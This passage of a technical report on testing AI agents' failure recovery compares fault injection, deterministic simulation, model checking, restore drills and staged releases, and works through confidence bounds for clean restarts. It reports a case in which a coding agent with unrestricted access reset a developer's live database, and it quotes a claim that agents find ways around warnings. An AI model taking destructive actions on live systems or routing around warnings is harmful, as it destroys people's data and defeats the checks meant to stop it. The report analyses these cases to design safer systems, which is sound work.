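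The mechanism is plausible. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that changes the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. The agent entered the live database's address in the field meant for the shadow one. Madden (2026) confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without prompting the user.

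According to SecurityLab, the command reset all 22 tables. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of changes, so two tables missing from that folder weren't recreated. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. It is impossible to tell from these accounts whether the model confused the two databases or only filled in the wrong field. Either mistake was enough to cause the reset because the developer had given the model unrestricted access to the live database.

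Madden blames the tools more than the agents, and argues that warnings are useless because agents find ways around them. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, and it stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure. It runs a planned change only if the marker matches the change's starting point. Madden is promoting a new product, but removing a dangerous option is a sound idea. The marker is a less reliable way to check which database the agent is using, because if the test and live databases have the same structure, their markers match and a change meant for one will run on the other.

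A test agent is safer without credentials for the live system. Where that is impractical, a destructive tool can check the address it is connected to against a list of live systems, kept where the agent can't edit it. A label inside the database is a weaker safeguard, because anyone who copies test data into the live system may copy the "test" label too.

### Methods that narrow the gap

No single method finds all four kinds of problem:

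| Method | Missing faults | Forgiving stand-ins | Changed versions | Mistaken environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection at every step | Yes | No | If the test upgrades a paused run | No |
| Deterministic simulation | Yes, including rare timings | No | If it includes both versions | No |
| Model checking | Yes, in the design | No | If the model includes both versions | No |
| Restore drill | Some | Yes, for the backup | Yes, for old data | Sometimes |
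| Staged release | Only those that happen to occur | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with real damage |

**Fault injection** means causing failures deliberately. The Atomix tests injected failures into a random 30% of tool calls, but a systematic test covers every possible failure point once. Suppose a trip needs five tool calls. Each can fail before the service acts, while it is acting, after it has acted but before the reply arrives, or after the reply but before the runtime saves it. That gives 20 single faults and 190 combinations of two. Because a model's choices vary between runs, each case needs repeating. With 20 repetitions, the single faults take 400 runs and the pairs 3,800.

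UndoBench injects only one fault per run and never crashes the agent between a reply and the save. This probably explains why LangGraph and a plain agent loop recovered at almost the same rate (46.5% and 47.0%). The test didn't use LangGraph's own restore function.

**Deterministic simulation** runs all the components in one program that also controls the clock, the network and every random choice. The developers of the database FoundationDB made the method well known. A simulated weekend takes a fraction of a second, so the program can try millions of orderings, such as an approval that arrives just as a lease expires. If an ordering breaks an invariant, the developer can replay it exactly with the same seed. The model's responses have to be recorded or scripted, so the simulation can show that the runtime handles a given decision safely, but not which decisions a live model will make.

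Model checking examines every state that a written description of the system can reach, as in Khan's work on resuming. Unlike any number of test runs, it can rule out a bad ordering completely. But the result applies only to the description, and a later change to the program can still introduce a fault, as happened at AWS.

**A restore drill** loads a real backup into a separate environment, starts the software on it and checks the invariants. Until someone has restored a backup, the rollback that depends on it is untested. The loss of a Swedish television series in October 2026 shows how damaging a failed backup can be, although the story first spread because an AI agent was blamed. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said the agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge* a month before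 the premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and found that human error had deleted the edit, with no AI involved. The programme director also said that a backup had failed. TV4 is not a neutral party, but its account names an official while the AI version rests on anonymous sources, so the case shouldn't count as an agent failure. None of these reports explains how the backup failed or whether anyone had tried restoring it before.

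The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Testing the backup by opening one finished episode might have exposed the problem while the original still existed. It would also have shown whether the backup included the edit or only the footage.

A drill can leave test data in use after it ends. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill should therefore run where the software has no live credentials, and end with a check that all test data is gone.

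**A staged release** gives a new version to a small share of users first. It is the only one of these methods that uses the real airline, but any failure affects those first users. A small stage also misses rare faults. If a new booker handles 100 trips, the operator has a 63% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of trips, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%.

To reveal a failure, a stage also has to include the situation that causes it. Knight installed its code over several days, but the new trading programme didn't begin until 1 August, so presumably no orders triggered the fault before then. A staged release of a booker should include some trips that were paused under the old version.

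### What 300 clean restarts show

Suppose an operator restarts the booker 300 times without a failure. If the restarts are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at *p* = 1% and lower at higher rates. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 restarts.

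A convenient approximation for the highest rate is 3 divided by the number of clean restarts:

| Clean restarts | Failure rate of up to | Failures in 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the test restarts resemble those in real use. If the operator always restarts the booker while it is idle, even 30,000 clean restarts provide no evidence about how it handles a crash during a purchase. Repeating one case also provides less evidence than testing different cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 80.7% of 1,440 undisturbed UndoBench runs, but the runs came from only twelve tasks, and Sah and colleagues give a range from 57% to 99%. If the runs had been independent, the margin of error would have been about two percentage points.

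An operator with time for 300 restarts usually learns more by trying each of the trip's 20 fault points 15 times than by trying one of them 300 times. However, this gives weaker evidence about each point, since 15 clean restarts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.
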